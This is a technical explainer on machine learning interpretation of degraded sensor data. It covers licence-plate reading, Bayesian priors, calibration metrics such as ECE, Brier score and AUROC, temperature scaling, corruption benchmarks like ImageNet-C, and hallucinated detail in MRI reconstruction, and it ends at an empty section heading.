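# Interpreting degraded and incomplete sensor data with machine learning: reliability and confident guesses

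## What a damaged recording leaves open

Interpreting sensor data means inferring what produced a recording, such as reading a licence plate number from a photograph or reconstructing an image of a knee from a scanner's signals. Machine learning systems, which learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, now do much of this work, often on recordings that have lost information to blur, noise, darkness, compression, gaps or a broken sensor. Such a recording may fit several answers, but the system usually returns one of them, filling in what is missing from patterns in its training examples. That answer can look as definite as one determined by a clean recording. How far to rely on it depends on how much of it came from the recording and how much from those patterns.

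Licence plates make a convenient first case because the right answer is a short, indisputable string. For *Toward Advancing License Plate Super-Resolution in Real-World Scenarios* (2025), Nascimento, Lima and colleagues filmed traffic on a road in Curitiba, Brazil. They kept ten images of the plate from each of 10,000 vehicle passes, five taken far from the camera and five close to it. A neural network built to read plates got all seven characters right in 85.2 per cent of the close images it was tested on and 2.2 per cent of the distant ones.

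### From the scene to the recording

A forward model describes how a scene turns into a recording. In its usual form it reads

y = f(x) + e

where x is the true scene and y the recording. The function f stands for whatever the lens, the sensor and the file format do to the scene in the same way every time. The term e stands for noise, the part that would come out differently if one made the recording again. Interpretation runs the other way, from y back to x, and it gets into difficulty when f turns different scenes into nearly the same recording. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, call the realistic scenes that could all have produced one recording, within the noise, its feasible set. For a sharp photograph of a plate, that set holds a single string of characters. For a photograph from two streets away it may hold thousands.

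Noise, such as the hiss on a phone line or the grain in an indoor snapshot, hides small differences in a signal but not large ones. Engineers measure it with the signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels. At 20 dB the signal has a hundred times the power of the noise, and at −3 dB the noise has about twice the power of the signal. Darkness makes noise worse because light arrives in separate photons, whose number fluctuates by roughly the square root of the average count. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons is off by about 1 per cent, while one that collects 25 is off by about 20 per cent. Below some light level the sensor records plain black, and in glare it records plain white. Nascimento and colleagues excluded night images because infrared interference over- or underexposed so many plates that even the close ones were hard to read.

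Blur from a shaky hand or a fast car spreads each point of the scene over its neighbours, so every pixel records an average. Averaging preserves broad shapes but loses fine strokes, such as the one that distinguishes a B from an 8 on a licence plate. Low resolution has much the same effect. Compression discards detail to save space. JPEG, the common photo format, divides an image into small blocks and stores the fine structure of each block coarsely or not at all. In *Learning to Decipher License Plates in Severely Degraded Images*, Kaiser, Schirrmacher and colleagues consider compression probably the most widespread degradation in real police investigations. Earlier plate-reading studies had ignored it.

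When samples are missing, f deletes part of the scene. For example, a phone call drops syllables, or an MRI scanner skips some measurements to shorten the scan. Jin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates*, add the less familiar case of instruments that record a wave's strength but lose its phase, the position of its crests. In the extreme case, the sensor fails and f returns the same value whatever the scene. A stuck thermometer reads 21 degrees all winter, and you can't tell from the number alone that it carries no information about the temperature.

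People are poor judges of how much information a damaged recording still holds. *Deciphering Severely Degraded License Plates* (Agarwal, Tran and colleagues, 2017) showed that plate images about 20 pixels wide contain usable information that people cannot extract. Lorch, Agarwal and Farid (2019), in *Forensic Reconstruction of Severely Degraded License Plates*, then measured how much a network could recover as image quality fell. They shrank 1,000 photographs of real American plates, added noise, and counted how many characters the network identified. At 55 pixels across and a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, it identified 96.2 per cent. At 25 pixels and 3 dB it identified 72.9 per cent, compared with 33.3 per cent for people on a similar task. At 12 pixels and −3 dB it identified 13.5 per cent.

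Even on the worst images, the network did better than the 2.7 per cent expected from blind guessing among its 37 options. Those images may still contain some information about the characters, but a network could also beat 2.7 per cent without using the image, by learning how long plates tend to be. One of the 37 options is "no character", which is correct for the last place of any plate with fewer than seven characters, and at least 409 plates in the collection had only six.

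### Weighing the recording against expectation

A system's prior is the probability it gives each answer before it uses the recording, based on what it has learned about plates in general. Some of the patterns it learns are set by law. Kaiser and colleagues list the rules for ordinary Czech plates, which start with a digit from 1 to 9, then have one of fourteen region letters, have only digits in the last four places and never use G, O, Q or W. Schirrmacher, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Probabilistic Deep Learning Methods for License Plate Recognition*, note that a network learns which characters can appear in each position from its training plates, without being programmed with the rules, and that this can cause errors on plates from elsewhere.

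Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine a prior with a recording:

P(x | y) = P(y | x) × P(x) / P(y)

P(x) is the prior probability of answer x. P(y | x) is the likelihood, the probability of getting recording y if x were true. Multiplying the two and dividing by P(y), so that the probabilities of all the answers sum to one, gives the posterior P(x | y), the probability of x given the recording. Few plate readers compute these quantities separately, but a well-trained one should approximate the posterior.

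In a blurry photograph of a Brazilian license plate, the fifth character could be either B or 8. That character is a letter on newer plates, which use the format of the South American trade bloc Mercosur, and a digit on older ones. *ICPR 2026 Competition on Low-Resolution License Plate Recognition* (Laroca, Nascimento and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest on reading distant plates in which four out of five test plates had the newer format. This gives a prior of roughly 0.8 for B and 0.2 for 8, although the real figure would also depend on how often each letter and digit occurs. If a B would produce an image like this with probability 0.30 and an 8 with probability 0.25, multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24 for B and 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 for 8. The posterior for B is then 0.24 / 0.29, or about 0.83.

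A system that reports "B, 83 per cent" on this photograph would have reported 80 per cent without opening the file. The image moved the answer by three points. Changing one ingredient at a time shows where the confidence comes from:

| Situation | Prior for B | Likelihood if B / if 8 | Posterior for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurry image | 0.8 | 0.30 / 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Sharp image | 0.8 | 0.30 / 0.01 | 0.99 |
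| Dead camera, black frame | 0.8 | equal | 0.80 |
| Blurry image, even prior | 0.5 | 0.30 / 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Blurry image, mostly older plates | 0.2 | 0.30 / 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Sharp image, mostly older plates | 0.2 | 0.30 / 0.01 | 0.88 |

With an even prior, the blurry image gives a probability of 0.55, barely better than a coin toss. That is a fair measure of the evidence in the photograph itself.

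Still, the 83 per cent is calibrated, meaning that it matches the share of right answers: of every hundred plates in this traffic that yield such an image, about 83 carry a B. No single plate could show whether 83 was the right figure. Kläs (2018), in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning*, makes this point about uncertainty estimates generally, which one can only check in batches. But a detective has one car to find, and the photograph adds almost no evidence about that car. If he takes the 83 per cent as the evidence of the photograph alone and then adds his own knowledge that four plates in five have the newer format, he will count the same fact twice and arrive at 95 per cent.

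The system also stays calibrated only while its prior fits the plates it sees. If the camera is moved to a yard full of old lorries, where four plates in five have a digit in fifth place, the correct posterior for B is 0.23, but a system that keeps its old prior still returns 0.83. With a sharp image the error is smaller. The system returns 0.99 when the correct value is 0.88, and B is the better answer either way. No image can correct a prior of zero, because zero times any likelihood is zero. The second- and fifth-placed teams in the contest built the two Brazilian layouts into their systems as constraints on the output. This is sensible for ordinary plates, but a system that permits only those layouts will misread a plate with any other, however good the photograph.

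A higher posterior should come from better evidence about the same plate. Five frames that each favour B by 0.30 to 0.25 would together favour it by about 2.5 to 1 and raise the posterior from 0.83 to 0.91 if their errors were independent, though errors in consecutive frames from one camera are not quite independent. When Nascimento and colleagues let five enhanced images vote on each character, the share of fully correct plates rose from 29.9 to 42.3 per cent. Enhancement alone had already raised the share from 2.2 to 29.9 per cent, but that gain is harder to explain. A program computes the enlarged image from the small one, so the enlargement cannot contain any information about the plate that the small image lacked. Anything it adds comes from other plates, including knowledge of how letters look after shrinking, which lets the reader use evidence already present in the small image.

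A system can evidently read plates well without giving informative confidence scores. The winner of the contest read 82.13 per cent of the plates correctly. The third-placed system read 80.17 per cent correctly, but its average confidence was only 2.38 percentage points higher on right answers than on wrong ones. The sixth-placed system read 79.50 per cent correctly, with a gap of 20.47 points.

### Doubt from the recording, doubt from unfamiliar input

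The blurry photograph leaves room for doubt even if the system has a perfect model of local traffic. The lorry yard causes trouble because its plates differ from the training plates. Statisticians call doubt that comes from the data aleatoric, and doubt that comes from gaps in what the system has learned epistemic. The Lamarr Institute's *Uncertainty estimation* illustrated both in 2022 with pedestrians and self-driving cars. A person half hidden behind a van, or out at night, gives the car's software too little information. A person in a lion costume at carnival may stand in perfect light and still resemble nothing in the training data.

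More training examples reduce epistemic doubt, as *JUCAL* (2026) explains, but aleatoric doubt remains until someone measures something further about the case, such as a second frame of the plate. Lorch and colleagues' experiment shows both kinds. Their network, trained on simple synthetic plates, identified 82.8 per cent of characters on new synthetic plates at 25 pixels and 3 dB, but only 39.8 per cent on real plates with the same width and noise. More realistic synthetic training raised the second figure to 55.1 per cent, and training on real photographs raised it to 72.9. Because the test images stayed the same, the 33 points between 39.8 and 72.9 reflect the network's unfamiliarity with real plates. Some of the remaining 27 points presumably reflect the images themselves and could not be recovered by more training.

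Many authors define aleatoric uncertainty as the kind that can't be reduced and epistemic uncertainty as the kind that can. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) reviews objections to this definition, including that the source of a doubt and its reducibility are separate questions. The second frame, for example, reduces a doubt that the definition labels irreducible. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which is random by convention but predictable to anyone who knew the coin's exact physical state, so the label depends on what the analyst chose to model. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds the whole scheme contradictory and proposes to replace it. For poor recordings, dividing uncertainty by source still seems useful enough, because the source determines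 whether an engineer should look for a better camera or for more examples.

Missing information and unfamiliar input often occur together. A kind of blur that was absent from the training data causes both, and Schirrmacher and colleagues warn that networks then tend to fail silently. Kläs offers a reason why a system may not lower its confidence when the image is bad. Low resolution does not help identify the object in an image, so training tends to discard information about resolution, although a sensible confidence estimate would need it.

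### Hallucination and ordinary misreading

Jin and colleagues define a hallucination as content that the reconstruction procedure introduces or strongly amplifies, that looks like meaningful structure, and that is untrue to the scene in a way the measurement does not justify. They do not count flaws such as softness or missing texture in a restored photograph. Their definition does include visible artefacts, which an observer can often spot from the output alone. Iagaru and colleagues require the false detail to be realistic, which makes it more dangerous because an observer cannot detect it from the output alone.

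Their formal version starts from a true scene x and a false detail d. A reconstruction method hallucinates d if x + d is itself a realistic scene and the method's output stays close to x + d, and away from x, over a range of noise. If the method is also consistent, meaning that its output, put back through the forward model f, reproduces the recording y to within the noise, then d must be almost invisible in the recording. If the noise never exceeds ε, f(x) and f(x + d) both lie within ε of y, so they lie within 2ε of each other, a difference that noise alone can account for. *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (2020), which deals with scanners that build a picture from projections, analyses the changes to a scene that leave the recording unchanged, and attributes false structure among them to the prior.

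Suppose a sharp photograph of a number plate shows a B, and the evidence favours B over 8 by thirty to one. If the network returns 8, it has misread the photograph, and anyone who looks at the photograph can correct the error. Now suppose the photograph is blurry and favours B by only 1.2 to 1. An enhancement program turns it into a crisp B, but the plate actually carries an 8. Nearly everything else in the enhanced letter came from the program's prior. Checking the original photograph will not expose the error, because it fits both characters. If the plate had carried a B, the enhanced letter would have been correct, but the photograph would have supported it no more strongly.

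Iagaru and colleagues call hallucination a fuzzy concept and say that the boundary between the two kinds of error depends on what each application can accept. A feature may be useless for precise measurement and still help a diagnosis. They reproduce brain scans of two patients, made with an accelerated MRI method that uses learned reconstruction. These scans have less noise than the standard ones and look slightly better overall, but they also show new marks in the temporal lobes that a doctor could take for disease. Other images from the same examinations confirmed that there were no lesions there.

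## Classifiers on corrupted input, and how reliability is measured

The simplest system that interprets a recording is a classifier, which picks one label from a fixed list. A license plate reader, for example, labels a character as a B or an 8 and attaches a confidence to its choice. As images get worse, confidence usually falls more slowly than accuracy, which makes it harder for users to tell a reliable reading from a guess. Some classifiers even report high confidence for images that contain nothing.

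### From scores to confidence

For every label on its list, a neural network computes a raw score, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax formula then turns the scores z_1 to z_K of the K labels into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

Suppose a network with only three labels gives B a score of 5, D a score of 3 and R a score of 1. The exponentials of those scores are 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, which add up to 171.2. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 0.867 for B, 0.117 for D and 0.016 for R. The network outputs "B", and its confidence is the highest probability, 0.867.

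Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of −5, −7 and −9 also give B a probability of 0.867, even though a network might produce such low scores for an image that resembles none of the letters. The division makes the probabilities of the listed labels sum to one, so none is left for "unreadable". The nearest equivalent is an even spread, with 1/K for each label, but ordinary training does nothing to make a network produce one for an unreadable image, because every training image has a correct label and training raises the probability of that label. An engineer can add "unreadable" to the list and supply examples, though an image with damage unlike those examples may still be confidently labelled as a letter.

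The correct probabilities for an empty image are sometimes uneven across the classes. For the dead camera's black frame, the correct probability of B was 0.80.

### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large family of networks makes predictions with almost full confidence on inputs that are extreme enough. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) is a common network component that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from ReLUs divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, each label's score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant.

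The proof takes an image x and multiplies all its pixel values by a growing factor α. There are only finitely many regions, so from some point on the scaled image stays inside a single one. The score of label k there is

z_k = α (v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k holds the weights for that label and a_k is its constant. The label with the largest v_k · x pulls ahead, and its lead over every other label grows in proportion to α. With two labels, a lead of 2 gives a confidence of 0.88 and a lead of 10 gives 0.99995. Confidence therefore approaches 1 for almost every starting image. The theorem requires only that no two labels have identical weights within a region, which trained networks almost always satisfy.

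Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum and a photograph cannot be scaled up without limit. They therefore tested networks trained on standard collections, including CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They scaled up images of random noise until the network was 99.9 per cent confident. For the CIFAR-10 network, the median scaling factor was 8.1. When they cut the pixel values back to the permitted range, the network was still more than 95 per cent confident on 99.9 per cent of the images. At a factor of 8.1, this cut leaves about seven-eighths of the values at their maximum, so the images have something in common with overexposed photographs.

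Darkness instead shrinks pixel values towards zero. In the limit, every scene produces the same black frame, so the network gives the same answer to all of them. The theorem does not predict how confident that answer will be, so finding out requires a test.

In one such test, an empty-input control, the tester removes the recording or replaces it with silence or noise, so any specific answer must come from the system. Hein and colleagues' unscaled noise images can serve as this kind of control. They made half of the images by shuffling the pixels of training images and half from random values, then smoothed them all. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common categories, so a sensible confidence on noise would be 0.10. The CIFAR-10 network averaged 0.825, not far below the 0.949 it averaged on real test photographs, of which it classified 91 per cent correctly. A network trained on CIFAR-100, which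 has a hundred categories, averaged 0.614 on noise, where 0.01 would have been sensible.

Developers can easily train a network to pass such a control. When Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training of a CIFAR-10 network and rewarded it for spreading probability evenly across its categories on them, its confidence on noise dropped to 0.100, while its error rate on real photographs stayed at 8.87 per cent. But its confidence on photographs from CIFAR-100, which show objects outside its categories, fell only from 0.764 to 0.761. The network had learned to recognise noise, which is much easier than recognising that an image contains none of its categories. A tester therefore needs some empty inputs of a type that the developer did not use in training.

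### Measuring whether confidence is any use

Expected calibration error, or ECE, compares confidence with accuracy. It sorts n answers into M groups with similar confidence and averages the gap between the two:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |acc_m − conf_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in group m, acc_m is the share of them that are right, and conf_m is their average confidence. The result depends somewhat on how the analyst draws the groups, and Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, note that small test sets make it unstable. A more basic weakness is that a system can score perfectly without using its input. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, point out that a system that always returns the overall frequency of each label is calibrated but uninformative.

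The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome. In its simplest form, which considers only the chosen label, it is

BS = (1/n) × Σ (c_i − r_i)²

where c_i is the confidence of answer i and r_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The full version, which Ovadia and colleagues use, compares the probabilities of all the labels with the truth. Lower is better, and on average a system gets its lowest score by reporting the true probability. The score also splits into parts:

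BS = reliability + uncertainty − resolution

Reliability is the squared calibration gap, so a high value is bad, despite the name. In the simple form, uncertainty depends only on the share of right answers. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between answers with different confidence.

Error-detection AUROC ignores the size of the numbers and looks only at their order. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

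AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_right = c_wrong)

A risk-coverage curve shows how well a classifier's confidence works for deciding which answers to accept. The user accepts only answers with a confidence of at least t. Coverage is the share of all answers that are accepted, and risk is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Raising t from 0 to 1 traces the curve, and if the confidence is useful, risk drops as coverage drops.

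Suppose a classifier chooses among four labels and always reports a confidence of 0.9. On 100 clean images, it gets 90 right. When the images are badly degraded, it gets only 25 right, as many as random guessing would be expected to get. The table adds two other systems that also get 25 right but report different confidences.

| 100 answers | Right | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Risk at full coverage | Lowest possible risk |
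|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, all at 0.9 | 90 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 10% | 10% |
| Degraded, all at 0.9 | 25 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.5 | 75% | 75% |
| Degraded, all at 0.25 | 25 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.5 | 75% | 75% |
| Degraded, right answers at 0.95, wrong at 0.85 | 25 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1 | 75% | 0% |

On clean images the classifier has a perfect ECE of zero, but its confidence scores don't help identify the ten mistakes. After the damage, ECE rises to 0.65, the gap between its confidence of 0.9 and its accuracy of 0.25, while AUROC stays at 0.5 and so doesn't reflect the change. The system that reports 0.25 every time matches its average accuracy and has an ECE of zero again, but a user still can't tell which quarter of the answers are correct.

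The system in the last row is as badly calibrated as the one that reports 0.9 for everything, but all 25 of its answers with confidence above 0.9 are right. A later correction can fix its confidence values because they already rank every right answer above every wrong one, whereas constant confidence provides no ranking. The Brier score reflects both poor calibration and poor ranking, but combines them into one number. It gives constant confidence of 0.25 a far better score than the last system, even though the last system would be more useful to a detective who could ignore its bad answers.

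### Temperature scaling

ECE became a standard measure for neural networks largely through Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They compared LeNet, a five-layer network design from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet, a type of network that was then among the most accurate. On CIFAR-100, LeNet had an ECE of 0.049, while the ResNet's confidence was well above its accuracy, giving it an ECE of 0.165. Guo and colleagues offer a plausible explanation but don't claim to have established the cause. A large network eventually classifies nearly all its training images correctly. Further training can still improve its score on those images by making it more confident, because few errors remain to penalize overconfidence.

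Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by one number T before applying softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / [exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_K / T)]

With T = 2, the scores 5, 3 and 1 become 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, and the confidence in B drops from 0.867 to 0.665. A T below 1 would raise it. The engineer picks the T that gives the correct labels the highest probability overall on a set of labelled images kept out of training. The ranking of labels within an image doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same. On CIFAR-100, scaling by T lowered the ResNet's ECE from 0.165 to 0.013.

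The method assumes that the images used to choose T resemble those the system will meet later. T is the same for every image, so the method cannot lower confidence specifically for blurred ones. With two labels, it does not change the order of answers by confidence, so it cannot improve AUROC. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, makes the same point about its own failed attempt at temperature scaling, noting that the method redistributes probability but cannot create a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones.

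### Designing a test with damaged images

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, a common set of damaged images for testing neural networks. They took the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and wrote programs to apply 15 kinds of damage, including low-light noise, defocus, motion blur, fog, frost on the lens, reduced resolution and JPEG compression. Each kind has five levels of severity, so ImageNet-C contains 75 damaged versions of the validation set. They ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a network handles damage it has not seen.

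When damage is simulated, the tester knows the right label and has the same photograph at every severity, so any loss of accuracy must come from the damage. The control isn't perfect, because Hendrycks and Dietterich saved all the images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with added noise also has slight compression damage.

To compare networks, they divide a network's error rates by those of AlexNet, an early image classifier. If E(s,c) is the error rate under corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is

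CE_c = [E(1,c) + … + E(5,c)] / [same sum for AlexNet]

Hendrycks and Dietterich average the corruption error over the 15 corruptions and express it as a percentage, with AlexNet set at 100. ResNet-50, a newer network, had a clean error rate of 23.9 per cent against AlexNet's 43.5, a reduction of 45 per cent. Its average corruption error was 76.7, a reduction of 23 per cent, so error fell proportionally about half as much on damaged images as on clean ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich also measured how much accuracy each network lost on damaged images, and found almost no improvement between AlexNet and ResNet.

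A single average over severities is convenient for ranking networks but hides how much accuracy falls as severity rises. *Later Is Better* (2026), which studies a way of speeding up image classifiers, gives accuracy at every level for one small model. The model classifies 79.4 per cent of clean images correctly, 70.5 per cent at severity 1, 59.1 per cent at severity 3 and 38.0 per cent at severity 5. The average over the five severities is 56.4 per cent, which would understate the model's accuracy for a user whose camera is slightly out of focus and overstate it for one whose camera is badly fogged.

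Averages can hide which of two models is better for a particular use. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tests classifiers along a continuous scale of image changes from 0 to 2.5. Across this scale, ConvNeXt-tiny's accuracy falls from 92 to 77 per cent, while that of a large CLIP model, trained on images paired with text, falls from 87 to 82. The first is the better choice for mild changes and the second for severe ones, but their averages are nearly the same, at 87 and 86 per cent.

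Pooling test sets distorts confidence measures more than it distorts accuracy, because underconfidence on one set can cancel overconfidence on another. Suppose a system reports 0.7 confidence for every image, and gets 90 of 100 clean images right and 50 of 100 damaged ones. Its ECE is 0.2 on each set. When the sets are pooled, 140 of 200 answers are right, which is 70 per cent, so the ECE is zero.

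Pooling inflates AUROC in a different way. Combining the first and third systems from the table above gives a single system that detects damage, reporting 0.9 on clean images and 0.25 on damaged ones. Its AUROC is 0.5 within each set, no better than chance, but 0.83 over the two sets combined, because most right answers come from the clean images. Detecting bad photographs is valuable, but the system still can't distinguish its right readings of a bad photograph from its wrong ones, and the pooled figure gives the impression that it can.

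Severity levels are not comparable between kinds of damage either. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) examines conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of labels intended to include the right one at a chosen rate. When the thresholds were set on clean images, the returned set contained the right label for 74.6 per cent of images with the brightness corruption at severity 5. With the contrast corruption at the same severity, it did so for 5.3 per cent, and three-quarters of the sets were empty. A test report should therefore give each kind of damage its own row.

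Even well-reported simulations have limits, because real damage comes mixed with other changes and nobody labels its severity. In *On The Reliability Of Machine Learning Applications In Manufacturing Environments*, Jourdan, Sen and colleagues (2021) used recordings from 16 gas sensors that aged over 36 months in an industrial test rig. They trained several kinds of model to identify which of six gases was present, using half the data from the first ten months, and all the models were well calibrated on the other half. Over the remaining 26 months, accuracy fell sharply for every model and calibration also worsened, though least in random forests, which average the votes of many simple decision trees.

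The gas sensor experiment is realistic, but it can't show how much of the loss came from worn sensors and how much from other changes around the rig. Simulated damage could separate these causes if the simulation were faithful, but Lorch and colleagues' plate reader did far worse on real plates than on synthetic ones. A system meant for a particular camera needs both kinds of test because they measure different things.

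### Confidence as the damage increases

Ovadia and colleagues used the same kinds of corruption as Hendrycks and Dietterich, but examined confidence instead of counting misclassifications. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, then applied 16 corruptions at five severities. For each network, they compared plain softmax confidence with several methods meant to improve it, including temperature scaling and ensembles, which average the predictions of separately trained networks. They fitted or tuned everything on uncorrupted data, as a developer who can't foresee the corruption would have to.

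Both accuracy and calibration declined as severity rose, for all the methods. For ImageNet, the spread of ECE over all the damaged versions looked like this:

| Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling helped, but proportionally much less where calibration was worst. On CIFAR-10 it cut the lower quartile of ECE from 0.057 to 0.022, but the upper quartile only from 0.288 to 0.180. Good calibration on clean test images was a poor guide to calibration on damaged ones. Ensembles held up best. Ovadia and colleagues tested whether this was simply because ten networks have more capacity than one, but doubling the number of filters in a single network did not have the same effect.

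In a summary for Google's research site, Snoek and Nado (2020), two of the paper's authors, wrote that temperature scaling "often made things worse on shifted data". The image results don't support so strong a statement, since the scaled networks did better than the plain ones at each quartile. The statement does fit their experiment on predicting clicks on online advertisements, in which they replaced categories in the data with random ones. The median ECE there was 0.113 with temperature scaling and 0.097 without it. A correction fitted on clean data may do harm or correct too little, depending on the direction of the system's original error.

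### Newer classifiers

Later image classifiers were trained on far larger collections, and some are underconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three older designs with three they call current-generation: ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA. ConvNeXt dates from 2022, so it is no longer very recent. On clean ImageNet photographs, the newer models were more accurate than the older ones, but their confidence was too low. ConvNeXt classified 86.2 per cent correctly with an ECE of 0.094, while the Vision Transformer, one of the older designs, classified 81.8 per cent correctly with an ECE of 0.038.

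Hekler and colleagues then tested the models on ImageNet-C, using 19 corruptions, including four extra ones that Hendrycks and Dietterich had supplied. As severity increased, the older models became steadily more overconfident, while the newer models' ECE fell. The same pattern appeared without simulated corruption on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of test photographs, where ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older models and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer ones.

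Much of this improvement comes from two errors cancelling rather than from the newer models learning to doubt bad images. An ECE of 0.094 from underconfidence means that ConvNeXt's average confidence on clean images was around 77 per cent, about 9 points below its accuracy. Suppose that blur cuts its accuracy by 20 points and its confidence by 11. Both are then about 66 per cent, so the average gap has vanished, even though confidence fell only about half as much as accuracy. Hekler and colleagues attribute the fall in ECE to this kind of compensation. They also find that confidence drifted away from accuracy less in the newer models than in the older ones, so some of the gain is real.

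The cancellation also explains why temperature scaling can worsen calibration on damaged images. On clean images it cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 by making the model more confident, but that removes the underconfidence that would have offset overconfidence on damaged images. For EVA, temperature scaling left ECE 0.018 higher than no correction at severity 4, and 0.034 higher at severity 5. A developer who expects bad input would do better not to apply temperature scaling to such a model, even though it improves ECE on clean images.

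The result may not extend far beyond everyday photographs. When Hekler and colleagues adapted their models to four sets of medical images, calibration no longer depended on the age of the design. Convolutional networks, which detect local patterns, were better calibrated than transformers, old or new. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested 16 image encoders on satellite-type pictures with simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur. ECE rose steeply with severity, and almost every model became overconfident. The results also suggest that accuracy on clean images is a poor basis for choosing a model. Under one kind of sensor noise, the correlation between the models' accuracy ranking and their ranking on clean images (1 means the same order, 0 no relation) was 0.05 at severity 3 and −0.13 at severity 5.

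The broadest evidence comes from Roschewitz and colleagues, who trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts, such as a change of hospital scanner or wildlife camera location. They chose natural shifts because earlier studies had relied mostly on ImageNet-C and similar synthetic benchmarks, whose findings do not always hold for natural shifts. Classifiers adapted from foundation models (large models pre-trained on broad collections of data) were consistently better calibrated than classifiers trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted images. Progress in calibration is therefore not limited to one benchmark. However, newer correction methods designed for shifted data did not reliably beat simpler ones. Adding a few unrelated images to the set used for fitting the correction helped more, but often worsened calibration on familiar images.

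*TrustMix* (2026) proposes a correction fitted only on clean images, and reports the lowest ECE, or a tie for it, at severity 5 on ImageNet-C and two similar benchmarks. Other methods sometimes did better on a measure that also accounts for how much probability goes to the right label. The comparison was run by the method's own developers and tested damaged images only at the highest severity, so it doesn't show how well the method handles slight blur. A low ECE at severity 5 also wouldn't be enough for someone who has to act on individual answers, since a system that guessed among four labels for every unreadable image and reported 0.25 confidence each time would have an ECE of zero.

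## Image reconstruction: how missing detail is filled in

A program that sharpens a photograph or completes a shortened MRI scan returns an entire picture, usually without a confidence score for any part of it, whereas a classifier returns one label with a confidence score. If the recording does not determine a pixel's value, the program still has to assign one, and that value depends mostly on what its training rewarded, such as a small average error or a realistic appearance. Diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator, instead learn what images look like in general during training and use the recording only when reconstructing an image.

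### Minimising squared error

The simplest method is regression. Developers take clear images x, use the forward model to compute a degraded version y of each, and train a network to turn y back into x. They score the network by the squared difference between its output and x, averaged over all pixels and images.

Suppose a pixel is either black, with the value 0, or white, with the value 10. Both are equally likely, and the recording fits both equally well. If the network returns the value a, its mean squared error is

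½ × a² + ½ × (10 − a)² = (a − 5)² + 25

The error is lowest at a = 5, where it is 25, so the best network by this standard returns a mid-grey that the true scene never contains. In general, the output that minimises squared error is the average of all possible scenes, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

This averaging makes the pictures look blurred. For example, if a row of five pixels changes from black (0) to white (10) from left to right, and the edge is equally likely to lie in any of the four gaps between them, the average is 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10, which is a gradual ramp instead of an edge. The blur may indicate that the recording does not determine the edge's position, but some real objects have soft edges too.

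A rare feature may not leave even a blur in the reconstructed image. Suppose one patient in a hundred has a small white spot at a certain place, and a shortened scan contains no trace of it. A network that fills in the average brightness would give that place a value of 0.1 on the scale from 0 (black) to 10 (white). This looks black, so the network would miss the spot in every patient who has it.

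Iagaru and colleagues looked for real details of this kind. They pasted blood vessels and a cyst into brain scans and adjusted them to have almost no effect on an MRI recording shortened eightfold. When they gave the recordings to a U-Net, a common type of network for turning one image into another, the pasted details did not appear in its output. The experiment shows that medically relevant details can be nearly invisible in the recording. It doesn't measure how often the network misses a cyst, because the researchers designed the details to be this hard to detect. A tumour-like mass was harder to hide, because much of it still affected the recording.

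Deep Resolve Boost, a Siemens Healthineers product, reconstructs MRI scans from fewer measurements than usual. In *Helpful Hints for Using Deep Learning Image Reconstruction*, a note for the company's customers, Zeller explains that the product learned to remove noise but must stay consistent with the raw data. It therefore tends to smooth regions that would be very noisy in a conventional image. Zeller warns that this can mislead radiologists trained on conventional images, where graininess is a sign of poor data.

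### Training against a second network

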